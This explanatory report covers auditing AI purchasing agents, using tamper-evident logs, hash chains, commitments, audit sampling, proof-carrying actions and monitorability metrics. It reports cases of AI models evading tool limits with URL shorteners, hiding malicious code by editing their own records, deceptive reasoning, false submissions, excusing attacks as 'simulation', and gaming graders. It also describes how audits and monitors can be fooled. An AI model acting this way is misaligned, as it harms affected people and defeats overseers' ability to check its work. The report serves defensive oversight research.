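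According to *Beyond tokens*, the field has settled on a compromise in which agents use ordinary language where people need to oversee the work, such as in final answers, and numbers to signal each other. But the purchasing firm most needs ordinary language between the agents. The final answer is a payment to an approved supplier, which looks proper whether or not the subagents favoured S, and the evidence is in the messages that led to it. The firm can require text at every handoff. Using different models for the three jobs would add some protection, because an agent can use another's cache directly only if both have the same architecture.

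## Recording actions where the agent cannot change the record

The quotes, tool calls, payments and messages between subagents are useful as evidence only if someone can still read them, unaltered, months later. *Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) lists five things an auditor has to establish: what the agent did, in what context, whether it followed the rules, who or what was responsible, and whether the evidence is trustworthy.

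### What the log has to hold

An investigator who wants to reconstruct the carton order needs far more than the payment.

| What the log holds | On the carton order | What an investigator can learn |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs | The instructions and the text of all three quotes | Whether the agent ever saw R's price of €9,400 |
| Tool calls with their parameters | The order number, quote number and payment date | What the agent asked for |
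| Results | The bank's confirmation or error message | Whether the payment went through |
| Blocked calls and retries | A first attempt that the price rule refused | Whether the agent reworded a request to get past a check |
| Delegations | The collector's message to the ranker | Where a false statement began |
| Approvals | The manager's name and the text the manager saw | Whether the agent misled the manager |
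| Versions | The model, its settings and the tools' code | Which system to rerun |
| Reasoning text | The chain of thought before each call | What reason the agent gave |

*Agent Flight Recorder* (Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner, 2026) also separates the call a model proposes from the command that runs, because the two can differ. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes cases in which Claude used URL-shortening services to get around limits in its web-fetching tool. If a log held only the address Claude entered, an investigator would see the shortened address but not the page it led to.

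A log can include every action and still lack the details a monitor needs to recognize a harmful one. Zhang, Yang and Xu (2026), in *Efficient Auditing of Adversarial AI Agent Behavior from Agent Traces*, tested a monitor that used simple rules to pick out suspicious actions for a model to review. In two of the harmful runs it missed, the decisive action was a click in a browser. The log gave the button's number but not its label, so the rules had no basis for flagging the click.

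Nian and colleagues prove that if a rule depends on a field the log never records, nobody can tell from the log whether the agent obeyed the rule, however many entries the log has. For example, an auditor can't check "never pay more than the lowest adequate quote on file" without the delivery date of each quote. A proper payment to R would look suspicious because supplier T offered a lower price, €8,700, for late delivery. Missing entries are ambiguous too, since a step may not have happened or the recorder may have missed it. Nian and colleagues suggest that markers at the start and end of each phase may be necessary to settle this, much as a line for every supplier settles whether the agent asked R for a quote.

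Fixed fields also make a log easier to search. Bindschaedler and colleagues planted a prompt injection in a simulated run and then looked for the safety check that had evaluated the harmful action. A keyword search of an ordinary log returned 79 entries, only one of which was correct, while a search by field returned only the correct entry. However, the researchers wrote the queries themselves and didn't compare their system with a mature audit product.

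They deliberately leave reasoning text out of their log. The text's form varies between models and versions, it may contain private or proprietary material, and a provider's contract may forbid customers from logging it. This is a serious omission for detecting goal deviations, because the reasoning may hold the only sign that the agent was looking for grounds to exclude R. A firm that is allowed to keep the reasoning could store it in a separate encrypted file and put only the file's hash in the main log. The firm should also keep rejected plans, since an agent may consider paying R and then drop the idea for a poor reason.

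### Where the recorder sits

An agent that writes its own log can omit actions, and if it can edit the log, it can also delete them later. AISI's *Incident Report* describes a similar case from July 2026, in which Claude Mythos 5, an Anthropic model, tried to insert malicious code into an open-source project on GitHub during a cybersecurity test. When someone challenged the change, the agent edited its earlier public activity to make it look harmless. AISI could still reconstruct the episode from its own transcripts of the run.

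The recorder therefore belongs in a separate program between the agent and its tools. A payment would go through it as follows:

1. The agent sends its request to the recorder.
2. The recorder writes the request to the log and checks it against the firm's rules.
3. If the rules allow the payment, the recorder makes it, using a bank password that the agent doesn't have.
4. The recorder logs the bank's reply and passes it on to the agent.

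The recorder writes the request down first, so a crash leaves an unfinished entry instead of no entry. If the recorder can't write to the log, it should refuse the payment.

This arrangement adds little delay. Nian and colleagues cite tests of Aegis, a system that intercepts tool calls this way and keeps a signed log of them. Aegis added 8.3 milliseconds to a call at the median and 23.1 milliseconds at the 99th percentile, while a language model typically takes 1 to 30 seconds to respond. It blocked all 48 attacks in a hand-picked set but raised false alarms on 1.2% of 500 harmless calls. At that rate, the purchasing firm would get about 120 false alarms a year on its 10,000 payments.

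The recorder misses any action that does not pass through it. Bindschaedler and colleagues acknowledge that their system protects the events it receives but cannot guarantee that it receives them all. Special hardware could prove to outsiders that the recorder ran an unmodified program, which would make it harder to bypass, but they leave this for future work.

A firm can also compare the log with a second record that someone else keeps. If the bank statement shows a payment to S that the log doesn't, the agent or a person got around the recorder. A separate record like this alerted AISI, whose security team noticed data leaving a test machine through Tor, a network that disguises where internet traffic comes from.

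### Linking entries in a hash chain

A recorder outside the agent's reach protects the log from the agent, but not from an administrator or from an intruder who takes over the recorder's computer. A hash chain makes their changes detectable. Each entry includes the hash of the entry before it:

$$h_i = H(e_i \,\|\, h_{i-1})$$

Here $e_i$ is the content of entry *i*, *H* is the hash function, and the double bar means the recorder joins the two pieces before hashing them. The table shows a short chain with made-up hashes of four characters, though real hashes usually have 64.

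| Entry | Content | Hash of previous entry | Hash of this entry |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | R quotes €9,400 | none | 7c1e |
| 2 | S quotes €9,900 | 7c1e | a94d |
| 3 | The agent pays S €9,900 | a94d | 03b8 |
| 4 | The bank confirms the payment | 03b8 | e6f2 |

Suppose an administrator who wants to protect S changes R's quote to €10,400. The hash of entry 1 becomes, say, 51d7, but entry 2 still contains 7c1e, so anyone who recomputes the chain finds the mismatch. The administrator can correct entry 2, but that changes its hash and breaks the link to entry 3. A computer can repair all the links up to the end in very little time. The chain is then consistent but contains a false price, and the only sign of the change is that the last hash is no longer e6f2.

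Deleting entries from the end of the log is even easier. If the administrator deletes entries 3 and 4, the first two still form a valid chain. Bindschaedler and colleagues tested changes at ten positions in a log of 10,000 events. Checking the chain alone revealed edits and deletions at nine positions but missed those at the last event, because no later entry held its hash.

The firm therefore has to store the latest hash where neither the agent nor the log's administrators can change it, such as with an outside auditor. Once the auditor has e6f2, nobody can alter or remove any of the four entries unnoticed. Entries made since the auditor last received a hash remain exposed. If the firm makes 10,000 payments a year and sends the auditor a hash every day, about 27 payments are exposed at most.

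A dishonest firm could also keep two logs and show one to its auditor and the other to a supplier. Each log's hash chain would be valid on its own, so the auditor and supplier would discover the deception only by comparing their latest hashes or checking them against the same public record.

The recorder can also sign its entries with a secret key, which lets outsiders confirm that the entries came from it. Nian and colleagues rank signatures as the strongest of four levels of protection, above hash chains, logs that only allow additions, and no protection. Only two of the approaches they surveyed had any cryptographic protection against tampering.

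None of these methods guarantees that an entry is true. An intruder that controls the recorder can write false entries and give them valid signatures. The deposited hashes protect only what the recorder wrote before the intruder took control.

### Checking one entry among a million

To check an early entry against the latest hash, an auditor has to recompute every later link in the chain. A Merkle tree shortens this work. The recorder hashes each entry, joins the hashes in pairs and hashes each pair, then repeats this with the results until only one hash, the root of the tree, remains.

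With eight entries, an auditor who holds the root can check entry 3 with three other hashes:

1. The auditor hashes entry 3, joins the result with the hash of entry 4, and hashes the pair.
2. The auditor joins this with the hash that covers entries 1 and 2, and hashes again.
3. The auditor joins this with the hash that covers entries 5 to 8, and hashes once more.

If the final result matches the root, entry 3 is genuine. Each doubling of the log adds one hash to the check. A log of a million entries needs 20 hashes, because $2^{20}$ is 1,048,576, and at 32 bytes each they take up 640 bytes.

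The firm can also use the tree to prove to R that R's quote was recorded, without revealing S's quote. But R could work out S's price by hashing every plausible quote until one matched the hash of S's quote. The firm can prevent this by adding a long random number to each entry before hashing it.

The Agent Flight Recorder combines both structures. It builds a Merkle tree for every 100 events and links the trees in a chain:

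$$B_t = H(M_t \,\|\, B_{t-1})$$

$M_t$ is the root of the tree for batch *t*, and $B_t$ is the value that the system stores elsewhere. If someone deletes a whole batch, the next link no longer matches. With the trees, the system detected every edit, deletion and reordering in the tests, including those at the last event, with no false alarms. It detected forked logs only when it also stored the values on a public blockchain, a shared ledger that no single party controls.

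The full system took a median of about 48 microseconds per event, though closing a batch could take around 30 milliseconds, and it stored 512 bytes per event. Bindschaedler and colleagues estimate that blockchain deposits would cost $2.30 per 100,000 events on a low-fee network, compared with $6,885 on the main Ethereum network. If each of the purchasing firm's payments produced 50 events, a year's log would take up about 256 megabytes, plus any reasoning text, and the deposits would cost $11.50 on the low-fee network. Most of the tests used artificial workloads, and the real ones totaled only 38 events, all from a coding agent.

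The firm probably doesn't need the blockchain. Bindschaedler and colleagues consider a hash chain and write-once storage sufficient for internal audits, and a timestamping service or a shared log may be cheaper when two companies trust the same intermediary. A blockchain is more useful when the companies have no such intermediary, for example if the firm and S blame each other for an order between their agents.

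### Legal duties and confidential data

Article 12 of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. Bindschaedler and colleagues point out that it doesn't require cryptographic protection against tampering. The duty was originally due to apply to most high-risk systems from August 2026, but the EU has moved to postpone it to December 2027. An agent that buys cartons would probably fall outside the high-risk categories, which include systems for hiring and for assessing people's credit. In China, operators of large models should keep logs of system and user activity under a national framework for AI safety.

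A detailed log is also a risk because it puts sensitive information in one place. The purchasing log would hold suppliers' prices, bank details and perhaps the names of their staff. The Agent Flight Recorder can encrypt each event with its own key, so a firm can give an auditor the keys to three events out of a thousand. But the system derives those keys from a key for the whole batch, so a court that obtained the batch key could decrypt every event in it.

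Deleting personal data is awkward for the same reason. The firm can't remove a person's details from a hash chain without breaking the chain, but it can destroy the key that decrypts them. Deleting one event's key isn't enough, because anyone with the batch key can derive that event's key again. The firm has to destroy or replace the batch key. Whether that satisfies data protection law depends on the country and on what the remaining data reveal.

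### Records that nobody had read

On 18 July 2026, Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models, was making up example tasks and carrying them out on randomly selected web pages. On one of these pages, the Philadelphia police asked for information about an unsolved murder. Claude filled in the form and falsely wrote that it recalled seeing someone in the area who matched the description.

ABC News' *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* (2026) reports that the police department's system marked the tip as spam, so it never reached homicide investigators. Anthropic discovered the tip on 28 September, 72 days after Claude sent it, and told the police on 7 October. The police called the delay "unacceptable".

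Anthropic could still quote what Claude had written, so the record had survived. The delay occurred because nobody noticed it. Claude's instructions banned making purchases, logging in, creating accounts, entering personal data and making destructive submissions, but not submitting ordinary forms. A program that checked the log against these rules might therefore not have flagged the tip. If the instructions had banned all form submissions, a simple script could have raised an alarm within seconds.

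Even a search for a known kind of incident can miss cases. Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts for cases in which Claude had reached the internet during cybersecurity tests and broken into real systems, and found three. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that the search left out some transcripts of runs with internet access. In August, while preparing material for METR, an outside organisation that evaluates AI models, Anthropic found those transcripts and then a fourth break-in, which had happened in January.

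Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. A first scan for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, flagged 9.2 million of them (about 2%). Claude reviewed these and found the same four incidents, but no others that were as serious. In all four, Claude was told during an evaluation that it had no internet access, but a configuration error had connected it. A log should therefore record what a run can actually reach, which may differ from what was intended.

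A model can also review actions before they happen, but checking every action uses many tokens. In tests by Zhang and colleagues, reviewing every action used an average of 47,800 tokens per run and caught 81.5% of harmful runs. Reviewing only the actions flagged by simple rules used 14,600 tokens and caught 72.8%. It also lowered the false positive rate from 11.8% to 5.9%, which matters for a firm whose agent nearly always behaves properly.

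*Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a classifier that Anthropic has since added to its own tests. It checks for attempts to escape a test environment and for unexpected internet access. When it flags a tool call, it blocks the call, ends the task and alerts a person.

### Replaying AISI's incident to find out why

AISI noticed its own incident much sooner. The agents' unsanctioned actions took place between 25 and 28 July, and the Tor alert came on the morning of the 28th. Staff began reviewing the agent's activity within minutes, soon found the malicious code, and stopped all the runs within an hour of the alert. AISI was partly lucky, because the alert came from general network monitoring and it had no monitoring designed to watch the test as it ran. AISI says such monitoring could have flagged or blocked the behaviour earlier.

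AISI then reviewed all 122 runs of the test, using automated scans and human experts, and found 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of them. Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, in nine of its 43 runs, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two. One agent had left public messages offering to work with others on the same challenge, along with accounts that later agents found and used. An investigator who read only one run would have seen only part of that exchange. AISI also searched about 40,000 older transcripts, containing nearly four million messages, for similar cases, as iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* reports.

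AISI needed its logs of what each agent had received to test whether a faulty prompt explained what happened. In some runs, the prompt had led the agent to believe that it couldn't solve the task without going beyond its intended scope. But other agents had the instructions they needed and behaved the same way, so the fault couldn't fully explain what happened.

The reasoning text was less helpful. AISI saw only a summary of Mythos 5's reasoning, written by a smaller model. The Record, a cybersecurity news site, reports that the smaller model at one point appeared to refuse to continue, writing that it wouldn't assist with plans involving social engineering and account compromise, and then resumed. AISI took this as evidence that Mythos 5's reasoning was deceptive. When a summary breaks off as a plan becomes harmful, investigators lose the part they most need to see.

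AISI therefore rebuilt the scenario as a simulation and ran it again. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) reports that the model often reasoned that its targets were simulated, as it had in the original incident, and that its reasons were invalid. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. The researchers found similar results with models from other companies. Anthropic saw a related pattern in its own four incidents, in which Claude tended to disregard or misread evidence that it was on the real internet.

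These results make an agent's logged claim that it thought it was in a simulation a weak excuse for bad behaviour. Järviniemi and colleagues warn that invalid justifications could make monitoring harder, and they advise evaluators to treat bad behaviour as important evidence of misalignment even when the model's reasoning mentions a simulation.

The purchasing agent could likewise write that it chose S because S's cartons were sturdier. The log would prove that the agent gave this reason before it paid, but not that the reason affected the choice. To find out, the firm could rerun the order from the recorded inputs, but give both suppliers' cartons the same strength rating. If the agent kept choosing S at the higher price, the stated reason would not explain the choice. The test requires the same version of the model, so the firm would have to run it before the provider withdraws that version.

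## Committing the agent in advance

A log can prove which reason the agent gave for choosing S, but the agent may have picked that reason after seeing the prices. If the agent has to commit to its rule before seeing them, the firm can compare the choice with the rule.

"Commitment" has two meanings. In cryptography, a commitment fixes a message so that its author can't change it later. In economics and game theory, a commitment leaves whoever made a promise worse off if they break it. For agents, Chan and colleagues suggest escrow payments, legal contracts and smart contracts, which are programs on a blockchain that move money when certain conditions hold. A smart contract could pay S on delivery, but it would need a reliable digital link to the warehouse to confirm that the cartons arrived dry. Legal contracts rely on threats, and it is unclear how reliably language models respond to them.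 An agent can be committed in one sense only. It might fix a rule cryptographically and then break it without consequence, or make a promise that it would be worse off breaking but that is too vague for anyone to tell whether it was kept.

### Fixing a message without revealing it

With a cryptographic commitment scheme, the author publishes a short string now and "opens" it later by revealing the message. Balan, Learney and Wood (2025), in *A Framework for Cryptographic Verifiability of End-to-End AI Pipelines*, describe two properties that the string needs:

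- Hiding: the string reveals nothing about the message.
- Binding: the author can't open the string to a different message.

A hash function gives a simple scheme:

$$c = H(m \,\|\, r)$$

Here *m* is the message and *r* is a random value, for example 256 random bits. The author publishes *c* and keeps *m* and *r* secret. To open the commitment, the author reveals both, and anyone can hash them and compare the result with *c*. The scheme is binding because nobody knows a practical way to find two inputs with the same hash.

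The random value is needed to hide the agent's rule, as it was to hide the prices in the log. If everyone knows that the rule gives suppliers a bonus of €0 to €1,000, in whole euros, for each point of carton strength, then without the random value S could hash all 1,001 possible rules and see which one matched.

### A ranking rule the agent can't adjust

Suppose the firm lets the agent weigh strength against price instead of always taking the cheapest quote. The agent subtracts a bonus from each price for every point of strength, then picks the quote with the lowest score. R's cartons are rated 6 for strength and S's are rated 7.

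| Bonus per point | R's score (€9,400, strength 6) | S's score (€9,900, strength 7) | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| €200 | 8,200 | 8,500 | R |
| €600 | 5,800 | 5,700 | S |

S wins with any bonus above €500. An agent that sees the quotes first can choose €600 and present it as a concern for quality. The firm can prevent this with a commitment:

1. Before any quotes arrive, the agent writes down its rule, including how to break ties. Software adds a random value and sends the hash to the suppliers.
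2. The suppliers send their quotes.
3. The agent picks a winner, and the software reveals the rule and the random value.
4. Anyone who has the quotes and strength ratings recomputes the ranking.

If the agent committed to €200 and then paid S, the recomputed ranking puts R first. If the agent claims the bonus was €600 all along, the hash doesn't match.

The commitment is useful when outsiders have to check the result. R can verify that the rule existed before the quotes did, and S can't read the rule in time to tailor its quote to it. For its own purposes, the firm could simply store the rule in a log that the agent can't edit.

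The firm has to close two loopholes. An agent could commit to several rules and open only the one that favours S, so the firm should accept only one commitment per order. The agent could also refuse to open an inconvenient commitment, so the software should keep the random value and raise an alarm if the agent doesn't open the commitment.

The commitment does not expose a rule that was biased from the start. An agent that knows S's cartons usually rate one point higher for strength can commit to a €600 bonus before it sees any quotes, but it has to guess the price gap. When it could see the quotes first, a bonus of €501 was enough. To be sure of beating any gap up to €1,000, it must now commit to a bonus of more than €1,000, and the firm can ask why a point of strength is worth that much.

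Recomputing the ranking also doesn't detect false quotes. If the agent records R's price as €10,400, S wins even with a bonus of €200, and the recomputed ranking matches the agent's. The firm can detect this by having suppliers sign their quotes. Strength ratings are harder to verify because someone has to test the cartons.

### Replaying a log against a reference

Recomputing a ranking is a simple case of running a trusted program on recorded inputs and comparing its outputs with the recorded ones. *PeerReview* (Haeberlen, Kouznetsov and Druschel, 2007) develops a version of this method for networks of computers whose owners may not trust one another.

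Each computer, or node, logs every message it sends or receives in a hash chain. With each message, the sender includes a signed copy of its latest hash, and the receiver does the same in its acknowledgement. Each then has proof that the other logged the exchange. Other nodes, acting as witnesses, collect these signed hashes, ask the node for its log, and replay the logged inputs on a reference copy of its software. If the outputs differ from those in the log, the witness has evidence that any other node can check.

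A node is exposed only when the witness has such proof. If a node fails to respond, the witness only suspects it, and an honest node that was slow can clear itself by answering. The signed hashes also reveal a node that keeps two logs, for example so that it can promise 8 of its 10 units of storage to one client and 5 to another.

Catching every fault this way takes many messages, which limits the system to hundreds of nodes. Accepting a small risk of missing a fault makes larger networks practical. In a network of 1,000 nodes, up to a tenth of them faulty, a full guarantee takes 100 witnesses per node. With five witnesses per node, the chance that at least one node has only faulty witnesses is about 1%, by Haeberlen and colleagues' formula. The formula applies only if the witnesses' faults are independent, so copies of one model that all favour S would make poor witnesses for each other.

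Replay only works if the software always gives the same output for the same input. Language models usually don't, because the software around them picks each token at random. That software can record the random numbers or always take the most likely token, but the hardware can still cause differences. Computers round after each addition, so the order of additions can change the result. In standard arithmetic, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 gives 0.6000000000000001, while 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) gives 0.6. The order inside a graphics chip can depend on the type of chip and on how many other requests it is handling. When two tokens are almost equally likely, a tiny difference can change which one the software picks, and the rest of the text may then diverge. A provider can force a fixed order, though this usually slows the model, but a customer who rents the model generally can't.

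A mismatch therefore doesn't prove that the agent deviated. A witness could replay each order many times, estimate how often the reference picks S, and test whether the agent's rate differs over many orders. But if the reference is the same model, it will have the same preference for S, so the witness could detect that someone altered or replaced the model, but not that the original model was biased. The committed ranking rule is a better reference because it doesn't depend on the model's preferences and is simple enough to give the same answer every time.

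Replay also can't show that the inputs were true. Haeberlen and colleagues give the example of a faulty weather station that reports a light breeze as a heavy gale. An observer could discover the error only from another source, such as a nearby station. Similarly, the firm could ask R for its own copy of the quote.

### A known chance of getting caught

Some checks, such as testing the cartons or phoning R, are too expensive to run on every order. *Security Against Covert Adversaries* (Aumann and Lindell, 2007) showed how to build a security guarantee around a known chance of detection. Cryptographers had mostly designed protocols either for parties that follow the rules but try to learn secrets, or for parties that may do anything. Protocols that protected against the second kind were often too slow to use. Aumann and Lindell proposed a middle category, the covert adversary, which is willing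 to cheat but doesn't want to get caught.

The guarantee is that if a party tries to cheat, the others detect it with probability at least ε, called the deterrence factor. In the basic protocol, one party prepares two scrambled copies of a computation. The other party opens one at random to check it and uses the other, which gives ε = ½. With ten copies, ε rises to 9/10. Cheating can still succeed, and the guarantee covers only the chance of detecting it. That chance has to be conditional on an attempt, because an adversary that cheats in 1% of runs can't be caught in more than 1% of them.

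The firm could apply the idea by auditing one order in ten at random. The draw has to come after the agent has committed to its choice, or the agent could behave well only on the audited orders. If a full audit always reveals a favour to S, then ε = 0.1, and the chance of catching at least one of *k* favours is

$$1-(1-\varepsilon)^k$$

If 20 of an agent's 10,000 payments in a year are wrongful, auditing one payment in ten at random gives about an 88% chance of checking at least one of the 20, and takes about 1,000 audits. Auditing one in a hundred would take only about 100 audits, but the chance would fall to 18%.

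The threat of an audit may deter S or the company that supplies the agent, since both have reputations to lose, but it may have no effect on the agent. The chance of detection doesn't depend on whether the agent is deterred, because Aumann and Lindell's definition covers all adversaries, including those that ignore the risk of being caught.

*Public Verifiability in the Covert Model (Almost) for Free* (2015) notes that in the original covert model, a victim who detects cheating can't prove it to others. In 2012, Asharov and Orlandi added a way to produce evidence that any third party can check. The purchasing firm would need such evidence to claim a refund from the agent's supplier.

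### Proofs attached to actions

An audit may find a bad payment only after the money has gone. Several proposals from 2026 require the agent to attach a proof to an action before software carries it out.

Gabbay (2026), in *Cryptographic certificates of validity for trustworthy AI*, turns a written policy into arithmetic, in which true statements equal zero and false ones are positive:

- "*a* equals *b*" becomes (*a* − *b*)².
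- "*A* and *B*" becomes *A* + *B*, which is zero only if both are zero.
- "*A* or *B*" becomes *A* × *B*, which is zero if either is zero.

Suppose the policy requires the payment to equal the lowest adequate quote and the bank account to match the one on file. For the payment to S, the first requirement adds (9,900 − 9,400)², or 250,000, to the sum. The sum therefore can't be zero, and the agent can't produce a valid certificate, apart from a tiny chance of error in the cryptography. Whoever receives a certificate can check it without repeating the calculation. The certificate can also be a zero-knowledge proof, which reveals only that the statement is true. The firm could then prove to a losing supplier that the winner was cheaper without revealing the winner's price.

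*Proof-Carrying Contracts* (Ciliberto, Rudi and Tassi, 2026) places the agent in a closed environment called the Airlock. Each tool call must come with a formal proof that the call will respect the contract, whatever response comes back. The Airlock derives the statement to be proved from the contract, and the agent finds the proof. Checking a proof is usually much easier than finding one, so the Airlock's task stays simple.

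Their worked example resembles the favour to S. A family hires a travel agency's agent, with a €2,000 budget and a rule that an agreed model must rate every hotel at least 7 out of 10. The agent notes in its reasoning that Hotel Belvedere pays the agency a commission, and tries to book that hotel. The Airlock blocks the booking because the hotel has no rating. The agent asks for a rating and gets a 5, asks again and gets the same recorded 5, and then books Hotel Aurora, which has an 8. The Airlock also holds the agent's €300 fee and releases it once the agent proves that it has confirmed the bookings and obtained a visa. This design goes further than a promise backed by a penalty because it prevents the breach.

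The Airlock blocked the Belvedere booking without detecting the motive. If the hotel had scored 7, the agent could have booked it for the commission even if a better hotel was available. The design also discards useful evidence. The log both parties can read contains only accepted requests, so the family would see two requests to rate Belvedere but not the attempt to book it. The family also never sees the agent's reasoning.

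*Cryptographically verifiable authorization for autonomous AI agents* (Llambí-Morillas and Fernández-Fernández, 2026) takes a narrower approach, using a zero-knowledge proof to link a specific request from a specific agent to a policy.

| Proposal | What an accepted proof establishes | What it assumes | What exists |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gabbay | The action satisfies the formal policy | The policy is right, its translation into arithmetic has no bugs, and the data are true | The mathematics, with a cryptographic implementation under way |
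| Ciliberto and colleagues | The call respects the contract in every case that the descriptions of the tools allow | These descriptions cover everything that can happen, the records match the world, the contract captures what the parties want, and the agent can't act outside the Airlock | Code and computer-checked proofs, but no evaluation of practical use |
| Llambí-Morillas and Fernández-Fernández | The request satisfies the policy | The software then carries out that same request | A small prototype that doesn't yet cover the context of the request |

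The Airlock's guarantees don't depend on the agent's intentions, so a firm can change agents without repeating the analysis. But the agent has to find a proof for every call, and nobody has measured how often it would fail or run out of time. The prototype by Llambí-Morillas and Fernández-Fernández also commits to the agent's identity with a hash that includes no random value, which they acknowledge doesn't fully hide the identity.

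### Committing to a model

A provider could pass the firm's tests with one model and then replace it with another. Balan and colleagues note that the replacement could be a model that is cheaper to run, since customers who use a model over the internet can't easily tell which version they are getting. To rule this out without revealing the model's weights, the provider can publish a commitment to them and attach to each answer a zero-knowledge proof that the committed model produced it. As of 2025, Balan and colleagues knew of no system that linked such proofs all the way from the training data to the answers.

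*Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* (Luck, Franzese-McLaughlin and colleagues, July 2026) showed that a model can pass a cryptographically sound audit and still behave badly afterwards. Many schemes are vulnerable because they let the provider see the audit data before committing to a model.

The main example is an insurer that wants to deny claims but has to pass an accuracy audit. It trains a decision tree, a model that sorts cases through a series of simple questions, on the audit cases with their correct answers and on slightly altered copies of each case, all marked "deny". The resulting model gets the audit cases right and denies almost everything else. One attack produced a model with over 99% accuracy on the audit data and under 30% on new cases of the same kind. The proofs were valid because the model was accurate on the audit cases. Comparing the training data with the audit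 data doesn't reliably reveal the trick, since the insurer can add copies of the audit cases until the two sets appear similar on standard statistical tests.

A related attack on fairness audits is closer to the purchasing example. The model appears fair on the audit cases but uses a protected characteristic, such as sex, to decide all other cases. A company that sells purchasing agents could similarly train one to be fair on a published set of test orders and to favour S on all others.

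Luck and colleagues examined nine published schemes and found six at least partly vulnerable, some of them only if the auditor uses public data. The remedy is for the provider to commit to the model before the auditor tests it on fresh cases, chosen independently of the model and its training data. Likewise, the agent must commit to its ranking rule before it sees the quotes. The auditor also can't keep reusing cases that the provider has seen.

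A commitment to the weights doesn't cover the rest of the agent. The same model can behave differently if someone changes its instructions, tools or stored memory. The firm should therefore have the provider commit to the instructions and tools as well, and log changes to the memory.

### Rules that miss the point

Commitments expose departures from a stated rule, so they can't expose unwanted behaviour that the rule allows. Haeberlen and colleagues describe a shared storage system in which each user declares how much space to contribute. If the rules allow zero, a user who contributes nothing has broken no rule, so a replay finds no fault. Requiring a minimum contribution makes the same behaviour detectable.

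Ciliberto and colleagues give the example of a travel contract that requires a flight and a hotel but doesn't require their dates to match. They suggest having another AI agent draft the contract, explain it in plain language and search for useless outcomes that would still satisfy every clause. The parties can then fix the wording before they sign.

The purchasing firm's ranking rule has a similar gap, because it covers only the quotes that arrive. An agent can commit to a fair rule, apply it correctly and attach a valid proof to every payment, yet still exclude R by never contacting it. The rule therefore also has to require the agent to request a quote from every approved supplier.

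## Testing whether deviations show

The purchasing firm now has a narrow payment form, a log that the agent can't edit and a ranking rule that the agent fixes before any quotes arrive. It still doesn't know how often a monitor reading these records would notice a favour to S. To measure that, it needs cases in which it already knows whether the agent deviated, and real deviations aren't labelled. Researchers have the same problem, so much of the work in a monitorability test is establishing the right answer without relying on the text the monitor will read.

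### Three ways to establish the right answer

OpenAI's *Monitoring Monitorability*, published in December 2025, uses three kinds of test. The last column of the table adapts them to purchasing.

| Kind of test | How researchers know the answer | Example from OpenAI | A purchasing version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intervention | They change one thing in the prompt and see whether the agent's choices shift | A medical case with or without the patient's own guess at the diagnosis | Tied quotes with the suppliers' names shown or hidden |
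| Process | They pick problems with very few routes to the right answer | A physics question that experts can solve in three ways | A quote in Swiss francs, which the agent has to convert |
| Outcome-property | The result itself shows what the agent did | A program that passes tests no honest program could pass | An order that no supplier can deliver in time, which the agent reports as properly filled |

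In an intervention test, the monitor has to judge whether the change influenced the agent. A single run can't show this, because the agent might have made the same choice anyway. If S wins 50% of ties when the names are hidden and 60% when they are visible, at least 10 of every 60 wins with visible names are due to the names, but it's impossible to tell which. The monitor therefore gets the maximum detection score if it flags at least a sixth of those wins. The researchers also tell the monitor that the change was present in every run, even when it wasn't, so that the monitor has to look for the influence in what the agent wrote.

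For the process tests, experts listed every known route to the answer, and other experts checked the lists. If a model gets a hard-to-guess answer right, it almost certainly took one of these routes, and the monitor looks for that route in the text. A model that invented a new route would look unmonitorable even if it explained every step.

The outcome-property tests come closest to what the firm needs, because all of OpenAI's involve misbehaviour. In one, the agent works on a snapshot of OpenAI's code and has instructions, hidden from the monitor, to carry out a malicious side job. In another, the agent's tools all fail, and the test measures whether it admits that it couldn't do the work.

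### A score that guessing can't inflate

OpenAI scores monitors with a measure called g-mean²:

$$\text{g-mean}^2 = \text{TPR} \times \text{TNR}$$

The true positive rate (TPR) is the share of deviations that raise an alarm. The true negative rate (TNR) is the share of proper actions that raise no alarm, or one minus the false positive rate. A monitor that catches 90% of deviations and flags 1% of proper payments has a score of TPR × TNR = 0.90 × 0.99 = 0.891.

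A monitor that flags payments at random, with probability *p*, catches a share *p* of the deviations and clears a share 1 − *p* of the proper payments. Its score is

$$p(1-p) = \tfrac14 - \left(p-\tfrac12\right)^2$$

which is 0.25 when *p* is one half and lower for any other value. A monitor that flags everything scores zero, and so does one that flags nothing.

Simpler measures depend on how often the agent misbehaves. If 20 of 10,000 payments are wrongful, a monitor that never raises an alarm is 99.8% accurate. The F1 score, a common alternative, combines the share of deviations caught with the share of alarms that are real. The monitor with a g-mean² of 0.891 would have an F1 score of 0.94 if half of all payments were wrongful, but 0.26 if only 20 in 10,000 were. Two agents that are equally easy to monitor would have the same g-mean², but their F1 scores could be very different if one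 deviates more often.

The 0.25 limit for guessing doesn't hold for every test in the suite. Process tests have no clear negatives, since a wrong answer may come from the right method and an arithmetic slip. OpenAI sets the true negative rate to 1 for these tests, so a monitor that always answered yes would get a perfect score. Guessing can also score well on intervention tests when the effect is small. In the example with the suppliers' names, a monitor that flagged one order in six at random would get a perfect detection score and clear five-sixths of the rest, for a score of 0.83. The researchers discard some of the weakest interventions. They also wrote trick cases, in which the agent mentions a hint but gives the hinted answer for other reasons, and found that their monitor rarely got them wrong.

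### Reasoning, actions or both

OpenAI used GPT-5 Thinking as the monitor and gave it three views of each run: the chain of thought alone, the actions alone (tool calls, their results and the final answer), or everything. The monitor did far better with the chain of thought alone than with the actions alone, however much effort the agent put into reasoning. It generally did best with everything.

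Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an Anthropic model, was an exception to part of this pattern. It was the hardest of the compared models to monitor from its reasoning, but relatively easy to monitor from its actions. All the monitors were OpenAI models, which may be better at interpreting other OpenAI models than models from other developers. Extra text can also mislead a monitor. While monitoring its own training runs, OpenAI found a few cases in which an agent's final response did this, apparently because the agent had written it to score well with the model that graded its work.

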